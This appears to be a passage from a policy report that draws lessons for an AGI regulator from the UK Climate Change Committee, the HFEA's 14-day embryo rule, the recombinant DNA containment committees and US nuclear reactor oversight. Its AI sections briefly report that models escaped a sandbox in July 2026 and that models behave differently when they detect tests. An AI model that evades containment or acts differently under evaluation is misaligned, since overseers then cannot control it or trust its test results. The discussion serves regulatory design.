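The Committee has had much more success with its advice on emissions limits than with its advice on how to meet them. Of its five main recommendations on targets and budgets between 2008 and 2016, Parliament adopted three in full and two in part. The parts not adopted were fairly technical. In 2011, for example, Parliament legislated the fourth budget at the recommended level, but the government did not follow the Committee's advice to tighten two earlier budgets.

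The Climate Change Committee's policy recommendations have fared worse. *The policy impact of climate change advisory bodies* (Dudley, Holmes and colleagues, 2026) matched recommendations in the annual reports of 2009 to 2020 with the government's written replies. Ministers responded to 592 of 700 and accepted 23 per cent of those, very rarely in full. According to *When do policymakers accept and reject policy recommendations?* (2025), a briefing on the same research from CAST, a British centre for climate and social science, the government rejected 47 per cent of the recommendations on cutting emissions and gave a non-committal answer to another 31 per cent. On adaptation, it rejected 49 per cent and was non-committal on 24 per cent.

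Written acceptance is only a proxy for influence, since a department may accept a proposal and never carry it out, or reject one and quietly adopt it later. Persistence seemed to help, as adaptation recommendations that repeated earlier ones were nearly five times as likely to be accepted as new ones. This favours a standing body, which can repeat its advice for years. Emissions recommendations that contained a number or a deadline were less likely to succeed, although they are the easiest to check afterwards.

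The contrast probably arises because a target twelve years away creates little political difficulty for today's ministers, while a rule about boilers or cars creates some now. An AGI commission should expect the same pattern. A government might readily accept a limit on systems that nobody can yet build, then resist applying it when a domestic company was about to reach it. The Committee's record is good evidence that a statute can get a limit adopted, but much weaker evidence that advice will make a government keep to it.

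### Criticism and political risk in 2025 and 2026

Some critics think the Committee has too much influence for an unelected body. Fisher describes the general worry that "rule by the knowers" is at odds with rule by the people. Defenders usually reply that the Committee only advises, since Parliament approves the budgets and ministers can depart from the advice if they explain why. Averchenkova and colleagues argue that the Committee's lack of enforcement powers makes climate policy more legitimate. This answers the objection about formal power but is less convincing about practical influence, because few MPs can check the modelling behind a budget, and in 2009 few wanted to question it. The problem would be worse for a commission on AGI, because even fewer legislators could assess its technical work.

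Other critics think the Committee has been too timid. *The UK's year of climate U-turns exposes a deeper failure* (2025), by researchers on carbon budgets and energy policy, accused it of failing to hold ministers to account as they approved airport expansions and shelved the phase-out of gas boilers.

The Committee's chief executive, Emma Pinchbeck, described it to Prospect in 2025 as a politically neutral body that helps policymakers use evidence. An adviser must object to some policy reversals to be useful to Parliament, but the governing party would find it harder to trust if it campaigned against every one.

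The cross-party agreement behind the Act has since broken down. In October 2025 Kemi Badenoch, the Conservative leader, said her party would repeal the Act if it won a majority at the next election. Ward (2025), in *Badenoch makes false claims in attack on Climate Change Act*, disputed the case for repeal. Andrew Bowie, a Conservative MP, then tabled a motion to repeal it for 2 September 2026 (UK Parliament, *Ten Minute Rule Motion*, 2026). In an opinion piece, *The Conservatives have traded conservation for a scorched earth policy*, the Liberal Democrat MP Heylings says the party dropped the motion the night before and suggests that Bowie's sudden promotion to shadow energy secretary may have been the reason. The Act protects the Committee only until its opponents win a majority in Parliament.

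In June 2026, two days after Keir Starmer resigned as prime minister, the Climate Change Committee found that the government had credible plans, or plans with some risk, for only about 58 per cent of the emissions cuts needed to meet the 2030 target (Gulf News, *UK must speed up switch to electric to hit climate goals*). Its chair, Nigel Topping, urged the next prime minister to "hold the course". The Committee also argued that faster electrification was the best route to lower bills and energy security (Carbon Brief, *CCC*, 2026). In November the ESNZ Committee, which scrutinises energy and net zero policy for the Commons, said that the government's failure to act on the Climate Change Committee's advice was already affecting people's welfare.

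That month Topping also wrote to the transport secretary, Heidi Alexander, about the rule that makes manufacturers sell a rising share of electric cars. The industry wanted the 2030 target cut from 80 per cent to as low as 50 per cent. Topping warned that weakening the rule would probably make the country miss its legal climate targets and, on the government's own figures, raise fuel consumption by 15 million barrels of oil a year by 2030, according to Primary Ignition's *CCC tells Transport Secretary that weakening the ZEV mandate would likely breach* (2026). The carmakers' trade body replied that the Committee was ignoring the billions manufacturers were spending on discounts to meet the sales targets. The government said it remained committed to its legally binding targets but did not promise to keep the rule unchanged.

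## The Warnock Committee and the embryo licensing authority

The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) regulates fertility treatment and embryo research in the United Kingdom. Unlike the two advisory bodies on pollution and climate, it can stop people from acting. Creating a human embryo in a laboratory without its licence is a crime, and the law sets a time limit on research, which the HFEA cannot lift. The licensing system and the time limit both came from a one-off inquiry led by the philosopher Mary Warnock. In 2016, research groups requested a "Warnock-style" commission on AI.

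### An inquiry that designed a regulator

In July 1978 a British woman gave birth to the first child conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body. The technique also gave scientists living human embryos to study, which no law had been written to cover. In 1982 ministers appointed Warnock's committee to consider "recent and potential developments" in the field and their "social, ethical and legal implications". The MPs who proposed the AI commission in 2016 used almost the same words.

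The Department of Health & Social Security's *Report of the Committee of Inquiry into Human Fertilisation and Embryology* (1984) lists 16 members, among them doctors, lawyers, social workers and a professor of theology. Only one, Anne McLaren, headed a research unit on mammalian development. Three members opposed all experiments on human embryos. Four more accepted research on embryos left over from fertility treatment but thought it wrong to create embryos for research. Only nine of the 16 therefore supported the recommendation to allow both. In a separate dissent, two members wanted the new regulator to license surrogacy agencies as well.

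Even the three committee members who opposed all embryo experiments wanted a statutory licensing body, because they needed someone to enforce the restrictions they preferred. The committee called setting up this body by far the most urgent of its 64 recommendations and said none of the others could have any practical effect without it. People who disagree about whether anyone should build AGI might similarly agree on a licensing authority, although they would want it to make very different decisions.

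The government took six years to legislate. In 1985 the Medical Research Council, which funds British medical science, and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists set up a Voluntary Licensing Authority to fill the gap. It visited clinics, approved research projects and published guidelines, but it had no legal power to stop a clinic that ignored it. Researchers had a strong reason to cooperate. In February 1985 the Commons had voted by 238 to 66 for a bill from the MP Enoch Powell that would have ended embryo research, and the bill failed only because it ran out of parliamentary time. In 1989 the voluntary body renamed itself the Interim Licensing Authority to hint to ministers that a statutory body should replace it.

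By April 1990 opinion had shifted, and MPs voted by 364 to 193 to let research continue under licence. The resulting Act's main restrictions on embryos took full effect in August 1991, seven years after Warnock reported. By then the voluntary scheme had shown that inspection and licensing could work. The access that AI companies now voluntarily give outside evaluators could prepare for a regulator in the same way. However, embryologists cooperated under the threat of a ban, and their science moved slowly enough to allow a seven-year wait.

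### Who decides, and what is a crime

The *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990* prohibits creating an embryo outside the body without a licence. Keeping or using one generally requires a licence too, as does storing eggs or sperm, or using a donor's to treat a patient. Doing this work without a licence carries up to two years in prison. No licence can authorise certain other acts, such as placing a human embryo in an animal, and these carry up to ten years.

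The HFEA's *Standing orders* (2026) divide the decisions by difficulty.

1. A licensing officer on the staff deals with certain administrative matters.
2. An Executive Licensing Panel takes routine decisions.
3. A Licence Committee, which includes members of the Authority, takes the complex or controversial ones.
4. An applicant can contest a proposed refusal before the Licence Committee and then ask a separate Appeals Committee to reconsider. After that, the courts will hear an appeal only on a point of law.

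Warnock's committee wanted each research licence to cover a single project under a named person. Applicants would have to explain why their aims required human embryos, and state how many they would use, where these came from and how long they would keep them. They would first need approval from their own institution's ethics body. Inspectors would compare the laboratory's records with the terms of the licence. Today, inspectors visit licensed premises at least every two years, and with a magistrate's warrant they can search a place where they suspect an offence.

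The health secretary appoints all the Authority's members, but the Act's *Schedule 1 The Authority* requires the chair and deputy chair to be lay people who have never been doctors, worked with embryos, eggs or sperm outside the body, or had a direct part in funding such research. Among the other members, people with that experience must make up at least a third but fewer than half. This ensures that some members understand the work while lay members hold the majority, and gives some protection against regulatory capture. A matching rule for an AGI commission would bar anyone who had ever worked for a frontier developer from chairing it, which would exclude many of the people who know most about the technology. That loss seems acceptable if the commission's staff have the expertise instead.

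The HFEA's milder penalties are weak because it cannot impose fines. It explained in a briefing for peers, *House of Lords debate* (2026), that suspending or removing a licence could force a clinic to close and disrupt its patients' treatment, so a fine would often be more proportionate. Speakers in that debate also raised concerns about inconsistent inspection standards, according to Mondaq's *House Of Lords Debate On Fertility Treatment Regulation* (2026). An AGI commission whose only serious penalty was to shut down a model that millions of people relied on would probably hesitate to impose it.

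The HFEA's powers also depend on physical premises. Some companies now sell fertility services online and leave only the steps that legally require a licence, such as egg collection, to licensed clinics. Patients often assume that the HFEA regulates the whole service. The licensed clinics have a good record. For 2024/25, the HFEA reported incidents in fewer than 1 per cent of more than 100,000 cycles of treatment, storage or donation.

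### Why 14 days

The best-known part of the Act limits how long researchers may keep an embryo alive. They must stop when the primitive streak appears, or after 14 days if that is sooner, not counting time in frozen storage. The primitive streak is a pile of cells at one end of the flat disc from which the body develops. It forms on about the fourteenth or fifteenth day, the last stage at which one embryo can become identical twins. The committee treated the streak's appearance as the start of the embryo's development as an individual.

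Witnesses had proposed several limits. The Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists suggested 17 days, when the nervous system begins to develop. The British Medical Association favoured 14 days. Others argued that an embryo's treatment matters only once it can feel pain, and would have accepted a limit set, for safety, a few days before the neural tube starts to close at 22 or 23 days. The committee conceded that development is continuous and that no single biological stage requires research to stop, but it set a precise limit because it thought the public needed one.

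Warnock separated the case for having a limit from the case for any particular number. The committee argued that people with very different moral beliefs still want some barriers that nobody may cross, and that this "wish for containment" was no mere whim. A standard such as "no research on advanced embryos" would not have met that need, because researchers and inspectors would have argued over every case. With a number, Warnock said, "everyone can count up to 14, and everyone can keep and examine records". BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* (2026) quotes the remark and reports that Warnock freely admitted the choice was arbitrary, though not in the sense that the committee "drew it out of a hat". The number had to fall within a defensible range, but within that range clarity mattered more than the exact day.

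A fixed limit also spared the committee from having to predict the future. The committee judged ectogenesis, the growth of a baby entirely outside the womb, too distant to assess, but a ban on keeping embryos past 14 days would rule it out whenever it became possible. This part of Warnock's argument applies most directly to AGI, since a limit on development could cover abilities that nobody has yet foreseen.

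The three members who opposed all research replied that a limit of this kind would not last. They noted in 1984 that some people were already asking for more than 14 days, and they expected the pressure to grow. The objection has some force, because a line that its drafters call partly arbitrary is harder to defend once there is something to gain by moving it.

### When researchers reached the limit

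For about 25 years the 14-day rule barely constrained researchers, because nobody could keep a human embryo alive in the laboratory for that long. In 2016 teams in Cambridge and New York kept embryos alive for 12 to 13 days. The bioethicist John Harris promptly called for an extension to 21 days, BioEdge reported. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British body, now says that researchers are destroying embryos at 14 days because the law requires it, whereas technical limits would once have stopped them.

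In 2024 the HFEA itself recommended a longer limit, under which researchers could apply case by case to keep embryos for up to 28 days, according to BioNews' *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*. Parliament would have to change the number of days in the law and remove or rewrite the reference to the primitive streak, which would otherwise still stop the work at about two weeks.

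Supporters of extending the 14-day limit on embryo research hope to learn more about miscarriage and congenital disorders. The Progress Educational Trust, a charity in favour, adds that the present limit discourages even projects that would end shortly before day 14. It cites polls from 2017 and 2022 and a public dialogue in 2023 as evidence that the public is open to an extension. The campaign group Right to Life UK cites the HFEA's consultation, in which 97 per cent of the 4,779 members of the public who answered a question about loosening safeguards on embryo experiments were opposed. Respondents chose to take part, so the figure is a poor guide to general opinion, though it shows how well organised the opposition is.

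By late 2026 Parliament had not changed the 14-day limit. In January a health minister said the government was still discussing the HFEA's law reform priorities with the regulator (Parallel Parliament, *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority*, 2026). In February the Nuffield Council announced a citizens' summit of more than 100 people to consider the limit, and in July the HFEA (2026) expected the Council's report that autumn. On 10 November the Dutch Senate voted 38 to 35 to let scientists create embryos for research, the issue that had split Warnock's committee, but the new law keeps the 14-day limit (Infobae, *Países Bajos aprobó una ley que permite crear embriones humanos*, 2026).

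The 14-day limit on embryo research has held for a decade since researchers came close to it, even though the regulator that enforces it wants it changed. This is encouraging evidence that fixed limits can last. It is weaker evidence about AI, because embryo researchers have far less money at stake than frontier AI developers, and no rival company is about to overtake them by growing embryos past the limit.

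The more awkward problem may be deciding what counts as an embryo. Scientists can now grow structures that mimic embryos from stem cells, without egg or sperm. The Nuffield Council, writing for the Progress Educational Trust, called for a law to distinguish these models from embryos and to ensure that nobody develops one capable of pain or awareness. The Act partly provides for such cases. Since 2009 it has let ministers extend the definition of an embryo by regulation when science changes. Ministers can also prohibit further uses of embryos by regulation, but lengthening the 14-day limit takes an act of Parliament.

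### A day 14 for AI

In *The Warnock Report on Human Fertilisation and Embryology (1984)*, the legal scholar Emma Cave describes the committee's regulatory model as relevant to other ethically charged sciences. Its relevance to AI depends on finding an equivalent to the 14-day limit on embryo research. An inspector can count embryos, knows which laboratories hold them and can read their age from a log. Embryos also develop at much the same speed everywhere, so 14 days means the same stage in 2026 as it did in 1984.

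Computing power is the closest match to the 14-day limit on embryo research. A developer can estimate how many calculations a training run will need before starting it, and an inspector can compare the company's logs with its chips and electricity use. But a given amount of computation does not correspond to a fixed stage of development, because better algorithms produce the same ability from less computation. A limit that was strict when Parliament passed it could be lax two years later. The commission would have to keep lowering the figure, and each revision would reopen the argument over where to set the limit, which a fixed number is meant to settle.

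Capability tests are more like checking for the primitive streak than counting days, because they look for the feature that matters. Their main drawback is that a developer may discover a dangerous ability only after the model has it, whereas an embryologist on day 12 knows that the limit is two days away. Scores also depend on how hard the testers try and which tools they supply, and Rost pointed out that some models behave differently when they detect a test. Testing repeatedly during training and stopping well short of the danger level would help, much as some of Warnock's witnesses wanted to subtract a few days for safety.

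A limit on autonomy would restrict what a system may do without a person's approval. A rule that no AI system may start a training run unless a named employee has authorised it would be nearly as easy to check as a date. However, the rule limits a system's permissions, not its abilities, and the OpenAI models that escaped their sandbox in July 2026 exceeded their permissions. Anyone who steals a model's weights can also set new permissions, and an employee could formally comply with the rule by approving every request without reading it.

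None of these measures could replace the 14-day rule on its own, but the Act uses two, the appearance of the primitive streak and a count of days, and applies whichever comes first. An AI statute could likewise stop a training run at a set amount of computation or at a worrying test result, whichever came first. It could also divide the power to change limits, as the Act does, which would suit computing limits in particular. Ministers could tighten a limit quickly on the commission's advice but would need a vote in Parliament to relax it.

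## The committees that set containment rules for recombinant DNA

In the 1970s, an American and a British committee decided how securely laboratories had to contain the organisms they made with recombinant DNA. The committees let most of this research go ahead, whereas the 14-day rule sets a point at which embryo research must stop. They are the closest precedent for a standing commission whose daily work is containment.

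Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. They usually put the result into a bacterium, which copies it as it multiplies. The researchers favoured *Escherichia coli* (E. coli), some strains of which live in the human gut.

### A moratorium and a meeting

In 1971 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg was planning to combine bacterial genes with SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist in New York State, heard about the plan from one of Berg's students and telephoned Berg to object that E. coli was "a bug that grows in your gut". Donald Fredrickson, who signed the first containment rules as director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, describes the episode in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991).

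By 1974 several groups were planning similar experiments. That July, in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974) asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of work. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including cancer-causing ones, to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. The 11 signatories also asked NIH to set up an advisory committee and called for an international meeting. They conceded that they were worried about "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

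Many scientists protested the moratorium, but all of them observed it, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. It probably helped that the pause lasted only seven months and that most of the laboratories depended on a few public funders. Britain's Medical Research Council, for example, instructed its staff to comply.

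The meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, with about 150 scientists, 16 reporters and a handful of lawyers. Huzair (2020) points out in *Risk and regulatory culture* that nobody represented the wider public. The lawyers warned that federal agencies would step in if the scientists could not agree on their own rules. The organisers drafted a statement overnight, and on the last morning the participants voted on it piece by piece. They agreed to resume most of the work under safeguards.

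*Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, published by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues in 1975, rests on two principles. Scientists should design containment into an experiment from the start, and the strictness of containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible, though according to the statement the estimates would be "difficult and intuitive at first".

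NIH created its Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) in October 1974. The committee first met the day after the Asilomar conference closed, and it drafted the guidelines that NIH issued in June 1976.

### From hazard to containment level

The RAC's scheme worked in four steps, which Singer (1977), in *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines*, sets out.

1. Check whether the experiment is on the banned list. The guidelines ruled out six types: using DNA from certain dangerous pathogens, copying genes for potent toxins, making plant diseases worse, spreading drug resistance to microbes that do not acquire it naturally, releasing recombinant organisms into the environment, and growing more than 10 litres of a culture known to make harmful products.
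2. If it is not banned, estimate the hazard, mainly from the source of the added DNA.
3. Assign a level of physical containment and a level of biological containment, so that each covers for a failure of the other.
4. Review the rules at least once a year. Levels start high and come down only when there is substantial evidence for lowering them.

Physical containment means barriers between the organism and the outside world. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, summarised its four levels in 1981.

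| Level | Main requirements |
|---|---|
| P1 | Good laboratory practice, trained staff, decontaminated waste |
| P2 | Biohazard signs, no public access, a steriliser in the building |
| P3 | Air pressure below that of the surroundings, filtered vacuum lines, safety cabinets |
| P4 | Air locks, decontamination of all air, sealed glove boxes, showers |

Biological containment means using a host so weakened that it is unlikely to survive an escape. The levels for E. coli ran from EK1 to EK3. EK1 was the ordinary laboratory strain, K-12, which does not usually settle in the human bowel. An EK2 host had further disabling mutations, and laboratory tests had to show that the inserted genes survived outside special conditions at or below a fixed, very low rate. EK3 required confirmation in animals, including humans or other primates. No organism had qualified for EK3 by 1981.

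The 1975 Asilomar guidelines allowed laboratories to copy random fragments of rat DNA in E. coli, provided the culture was small and the experiment involved no dangerous pathogen or known toxin gene. But the DNA of warm-blooded animals may contain hidden viruses that could infect people, so Berg and colleagues put such work at moderate risk, the third of Asilomar's four levels. It required gloves, safety cabinets, filtered vacuum lines and low air pressure, much as P3 later did, and a host that grew poorly outside the laboratory.

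The rules gave researchers a reason to find out what they had made. Once they had fully characterised a fragment, they could move it to a low-risk laboratory if they kept the weakened host. If they had purified it, knew its function and judged it non-toxic, they could also use an ordinary host in that laboratory.

### Funding as a means of enforcement

The RAC could only advise the director of NIH, who made the decisions and enforced them through funding. Any institution that took NIH funds for recombinant DNA research had to follow the guidelines in all such research, whoever paid for it. If it did not, NIH could suspend or end its funding for one project or all of them. The other federal agencies that funded this research then adopted the same rules (Congressional Research Service, 1982), which gave an advisory committee something close to regulatory power without an act of Congress.

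A biosafety committee at each institution handled daily supervision. It had at least five members, a fifth of them from outside the institution, and members could not review projects in which they had a stake. Under the 1976 rules, NIH staff also reviewed each experiment before it began. Expert review could catch things applicants had missed. One applicant to the RAC failed to mention that the species supplying the DNA could make a potent neurotoxin. A member who knew the species pointed this out, and the RAC rejected the application.

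By 1981 NIH knew of three violations of its rules, none of which had threatened health. That could mean that nearly everyone complied, or that nobody was catching those who didn't. A science writer who spent three months in a university laboratory in 1976 found that among young researchers "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules".

The NIH rules did not bind companies that took no NIH money. Members of Congress introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA in 1977, and none passed. In May 1979 the RAC voted nine to six, with six abstentions, to support making the rules compulsory for institutions without NIH funding. Joseph Califano, the health secretary, chose a voluntary scheme instead. Companies could submit their projects for review, but NIH could not penalise them for breaking the rules. Patricia King, a lawyer on the committee, called voluntary compliance "the worst of all possible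 worlds" and objected to giving a stamp of approval without any authority behind it.

The Office of Technology Assessment found no evidence that companies had violated the guidelines. Companies had reason to comply, since a court would probably have used the guidelines to judge whether a firm had been negligent, and Congress might still have legislated. But the office worried that firms that entered the field later and had not experienced that threat would take shortcuts.

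### Britain's Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group

Britain closed this gap by treating genetic manipulation as a workplace safety issue. In 1973 a laboratory technician in London had caught smallpox and passed it to two hospital visitors, who died. Huzair argues that accidents like this led British officials to think first about laboratory staff, which gave trade unions a natural place in the discussion.

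The Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group (GMAG) first met in December 1976. It had eight scientific and medical experts, four members representing the public interest, four nominees of the Trades Union Congress (TUC), two from the employers' confederation and one from the universities. Its early members included staff of the drug company Beecham and the chemicals company ICI, according to Hansard (1976).

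GMAG judged proposals one at a time and built up something like case law, whereas the Americans had a detailed table of categories. From 1978, regulations required anyone doing such work to notify both GMAG and the Health and Safety Executive, the workplace safety regulator. According to Taylor's *Regulatory Oversight of the Use of Genetically Modified Organisms*, inspectors then used GMAG's guidance to judge whether a laboratory was obeying safety law. Taylor was secretary of GMAG's successor and approves of the system, but it clearly differed in law from the American one, because a British company could not avoid the rules by declining public money.

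In 1978 GMAG also proposed a more systematic way of assessing risk, which the biologist Sydney Brenner had initiated. Assessors rated three probabilities: that the organism would reach a vulnerable part of the body (access), that the added gene would work there (expression), and that its product would do harm (damage). Assessors therefore had to spell out how an accident would happen. The method stayed in use for many years. The University of York now tells its researchers that it is no longer sufficient, because in many cases it was not a reliable guide to the containment needed, especially for newer and more complex modifications.

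### Criticisms of the two committees

Some critics complained that scientists were judging their own field. The committee that wrote the first American guidelines had only one non-scientist, and one critic described an early draft as "tailored to fit particular experiments that are already on the drawing boards". Defenders could reply that only a few members worked with recombinant DNA, and that outsiders would have struggled to spot something like the neurotoxin. Califano broadened the RAC in late 1978. By September 1980 it had nine molecular biologists, seven other scientists and eight members from fields such as law, public policy and public health.

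New members could not remove NIH's conflict of interest, because its mission was to promote the research it was overseeing. Its director said in 1980 that NIH must avoid the role of regulator. The Office of Technology Assessment suggested that another agency might be more suitable, which seems right.

Both committees also dealt only with safety, not with whether anyone should do the research at all. When MPs asked about this in 1978, Mark Richmond, a GMAG member, told them the group had agreed not to consider the social ramifications of the science. The narrow remit helped the committees reach decisions, but it left the question of whether the research should proceed to legislatures, which never formally took it up.

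Secrecy was a problem wherever companies took part. Fredrickson had opened the RAC's meetings and published its records to avoid accusations of secrecy, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*. But the committee considered applications containing trade secrets in private, and some members who objected stayed away, so those applications got less scrutiny. In December 1977 GMAG tried a compromise, under which it would show commercially sensitive proposals only to members who had no conflict of interest and had signed a confidentiality declaration. Hansard (1978) records that the TUC's nominees abstained from the vote and had not signed. By February three of the four had signed and were reviewing the confidential proposals, according to Hansard's *Genetic Manipulation*. GMAG's compromise is a workable model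 for an AI commission, which would have to see trade secrets and could not publish all of them.

Critics disagreed most about how quickly the rules should change. NIH made major revisions in 1978 and 1980, after which about 85 per cent of permitted experiments could be done at the lowest levels of containment. Some companies thought this too slow. Two European groups had gained about a year's lead in copying the genes of the hepatitis B virus while the American rules prohibited it. But the historian Susan Wright, whom Huzair cites, argues that scientists and industry pushed for the reversal once they saw that they could block legislation.

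The absence of a known disaster does not show whether the containment worked or the danger had been small all along. Lowering containment was at least a response to new knowledge about the organisms. The November 1980 decision to end federal registration and review for about 97 per cent of permitted experiments is harder to defend. Administering the guidelines had cost NIH only about $500,000 that year, and without a register the agency was much less likely to learn that a rule was failing.

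### How the committees ended

Ministers abolished GMAG in 1984. Hansard's *Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group* records the government's explanation that experts increasingly agreed the hazards, "though real, are less than had been feared", and that large-scale industrial use needed different arrangements. A new committee under the workplace safety authorities replaced it and included representatives of employers and employees, but no public interest members. According to HSE's *Scientific Advisory Committee on Genetic Modification (SACGM)*, the present-day equivalent dates from 2004, has no statutory basis and was recruiting a chair in June 2026.

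The RAC lasted longer because it took on gene therapy, which uses altered genes to treat patients. In July 1996 NIH proposed to abolish the committee and leave approval of gene therapy trials to the Food and Drug Administration, which had statutory authority over them (NIH, *Recombinant DNA Research*, 1996). By November NIH proposed instead to keep the committee but cut it from 25 members to 15 (NIH, 1996). In 2019 NIH turned the RAC into a committee on emerging biotechnologies in general.

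### Containment levels for AI

A commission on AGI could copy much of the procedure. It could sort systems by hazard, set security requirements for each class, ban a few kinds of work and require a review committee with outside members at every developer. It could also start with strict rules and relax them as evidence came in.

Containment is harder to verify for AI than for bacteria. To certify an EK2 host, microbiologists could put the bacteria in conditions resembling the outside world and count how many survived. Nobody has a comparable figure for an AI sandbox. Testers can report that they found no way out, but a more capable model may find one that they missed, as OpenAI's models did in July 2026. Unlike bacteria, models can also look for weaknesses in their containment and behave differently when they detect a test.

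Biological containment has no good equivalent for AI either. A crippled strain of E. coli was still useful to researchers, because they needed it only to copy DNA. Weakening an AI model usually removes the abilities its developer wants to study or sell.

Evidence also builds up more slowly in AI. About 80 per cent of the experiments under the American guidelines used the same strain, K-12, so each safe experiment was some evidence that the next would be safe. AI developers replace their models every few months with more capable ones, so a good record with one model is weak evidence about its successor. An AI commission should therefore expect to tighten its rules as often as it relaxes them, though neither committee had much practice at tightening rules.

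Funding conditions would have little force, because most frontier work is privately funded. A government could attach containment rules to its own AI contracts, but a developer with enough other customers could turn the contracts down. The British approach fits better, because a legal duty to notify applies to a company regardless of who funds its research. GMAG's union seats are also worth copying, because a developer's employees may be the first to see a barrier fail.

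## The nuclear reactor safety committee and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission

The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had an earlier and larger conflict of interest over nuclear power than NIH had over recombinant DNA. *Controlling the Atom*, a history by George Mazuzan and J. Samuel Walker, explains that after 1954 the AEC developed nuclear weapons, encouraged private companies to use atomic energy, and regulated those companies' safety. In 1956 a dispute over a reactor near Detroit showed how promoting an industry could interfere with regulating it. Congress responded by establishing the AEC's reactor safety committee in law, and in 1974 it replaced the AEC's regulatory arm with a separate Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

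### A warning about the Fermi reactor

The Power Reactor Development Company, led by the president of the utility Detroit Edison, wanted to build a fast breeder reactor on Lake Erie, about 30 miles from both Detroit and Toledo. A breeder makes at least as much nuclear fuel as it consumes. This one, named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, would use liquid sodium as coolant, which can burn or explode on contact with air or water. The company planned to generate 100 megawatts of electricity, whereas the government's experimental breeder in Idaho produced 1.7. In November 1955 part of the Idaho reactor's core had melted during a test that went wrong within two seconds.

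The company needed a construction permit from the AEC, and later an operating licence. The AEC consulted its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of part-time outside experts that no statute mentioned. On 6 June 1956 the committee reported that there was "insufficient information available at this time" to be confident that the reactor could run at the site without endangering the public. It had no evidence that the design was unsafe. But nobody had fully explained why the Idaho reactor could speed up as it grew hotter, and the committee wanted experiments to rule out the same fault in the new design. It also wanted proof that the building would hold if the core melted. It could not say whether the results would arrive before the company applied for the operating licence.

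Harvey Brooks, a Harvard professor who led the committee's work on fast reactors, was about 95 per cent confident that experiments would settle the doubts, but estimated that some colleagues' confidence was as low as 50 per cent. He thought the committee should take the most cautious view of the hazard and leave the AEC to decide how much risk the programme justified. This division of labour is sensible if the deciding body still has an open mind.

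On 28 June, with the application still pending, the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, told a House subcommittee that the company would break ground on 8 August and that he intended to be there. The next day another commissioner, Thomas Murray, read the safety committee's conclusions into the subcommittee's record.

The AEC had a legal duty to keep Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy "fully and currently informed", but had not told it about the report. When the Joint Committee's chairman, Senator Clinton Anderson, demanded a copy, the AEC sent one with a request to keep it confidential, and the Joint Committee returned it. The governor of Michigan, where the reactor would be built, also asked for a copy, but the AEC refused. Officials argued that advisers would be less candid if outsiders could read their reports. The argument has some merit, but a senior official had already given the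 applicant a copy in mid-June, so the company could answer the criticisms.

AEC staff agreed that the safety questions were still open, but expected the company to resolve them before it sought an operating licence. On 1 August the commissioners voted three to one for a conditional construction permit, with Murray opposed. Commissioner Harold Vance acknowledged that the AEC would not normally issue a permit before it was satisfied about safety, but feared that waiting might delay an important programme. The press release did not mention the split vote.

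Three trade unions with many members in the area challenged the permit. In October the AEC granted them a hearing, released the report and admitted that asking for confidentiality had been a mistake. It eventually won the case, and construction continued throughout.

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Report on Enrico Fermi Atomic Power Plant (PRDC)* (1962) considered a request to run the plant at up to 1 megawatt of heat, a small fraction of its intended output. In 1966 some of the reactor's fuel was damaged, and the AEC investigated the damage in several reports that Felton, an NRC records official, later listed. Although the damage does not prove that the committee's specific fears were correct, Brooks had warned in 1956 that such a new technology was likely to produce serious surprises, some from apparently trivial details.

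### Congress makes the advice public

In March 1957, after a staff study of the AEC's licensing, Anderson introduced a bill with three main provisions.

- The safety committee would become a statutory body, and would have to review every application for a power or test reactor.
- Its reports on those applications would be public.
- The AEC would have to hold a public hearing on each application.

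The AEC objected that these changes would burden the committee, discourage frank advice and delay licences. Anderson overcame this opposition by attaching the changes to a bill that the AEC and the industry badly wanted, because private insurers would cover only part of the cost of a major accident. A General Electric executive told Congress that the company would stop work on a reactor in Illinois unless the government covered more of the cost.

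An AEC study, also from March 1957, estimated that the worst accident it considered could kill up to 3,400 people and cause about $7 billion of damage. The experts who were willing to guess put the annual chance of a major release at between one in 100,000 and one in a billion per reactor. The study warned that such numbers had "no demonstrable basis in fact". Congress had to write the law without a reliable estimate of the risk, as legislators would for AGI.

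The combined bill became law on 2 September 1957. By November the committee was reporting on a test reactor in Ohio under the amended Atomic Energy Act (*National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA)*, 1957). The House had overwhelmingly rejected Representative Chet Holifield's proposal that an adverse report should prevent the AEC from issuing a licence, so the committee still had no veto. The AEC could still overrule the committee, but no longer in private. An AGI commission could copy this disclosure rule with little downside, provided it withheld details that would help someone steal or misuse a model.

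### Why Congress split the AEC

Anderson had also asked whether one agency should both promote and regulate nuclear power. AEC officials replied that a separate regulator would have trouble recruiting good engineers, who wanted to work close to research, and would lose daily contact with the AEC's laboratories. Anderson's staff found this argument fairly persuasive for a young industry but expected it to become less persuasive once commercial production began.

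The AEC kept both roles for another 17 years. Its handling of the Fermi case had made people doubt that it would be strict with an industry it was trying to build, and those doubts grew as utilities ordered more and larger reactors. The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 abolished the AEC and gave its regulatory work to the NRC. Its research, promotion and weapons work went to a different agency, and later passed to the Department of Energy.

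The officials still have a good point about recruitment. To attract experts from frontier developers, an independent AI regulator would have to offer competitive pay and close access to the models.

### Commissioners, staff and advisers

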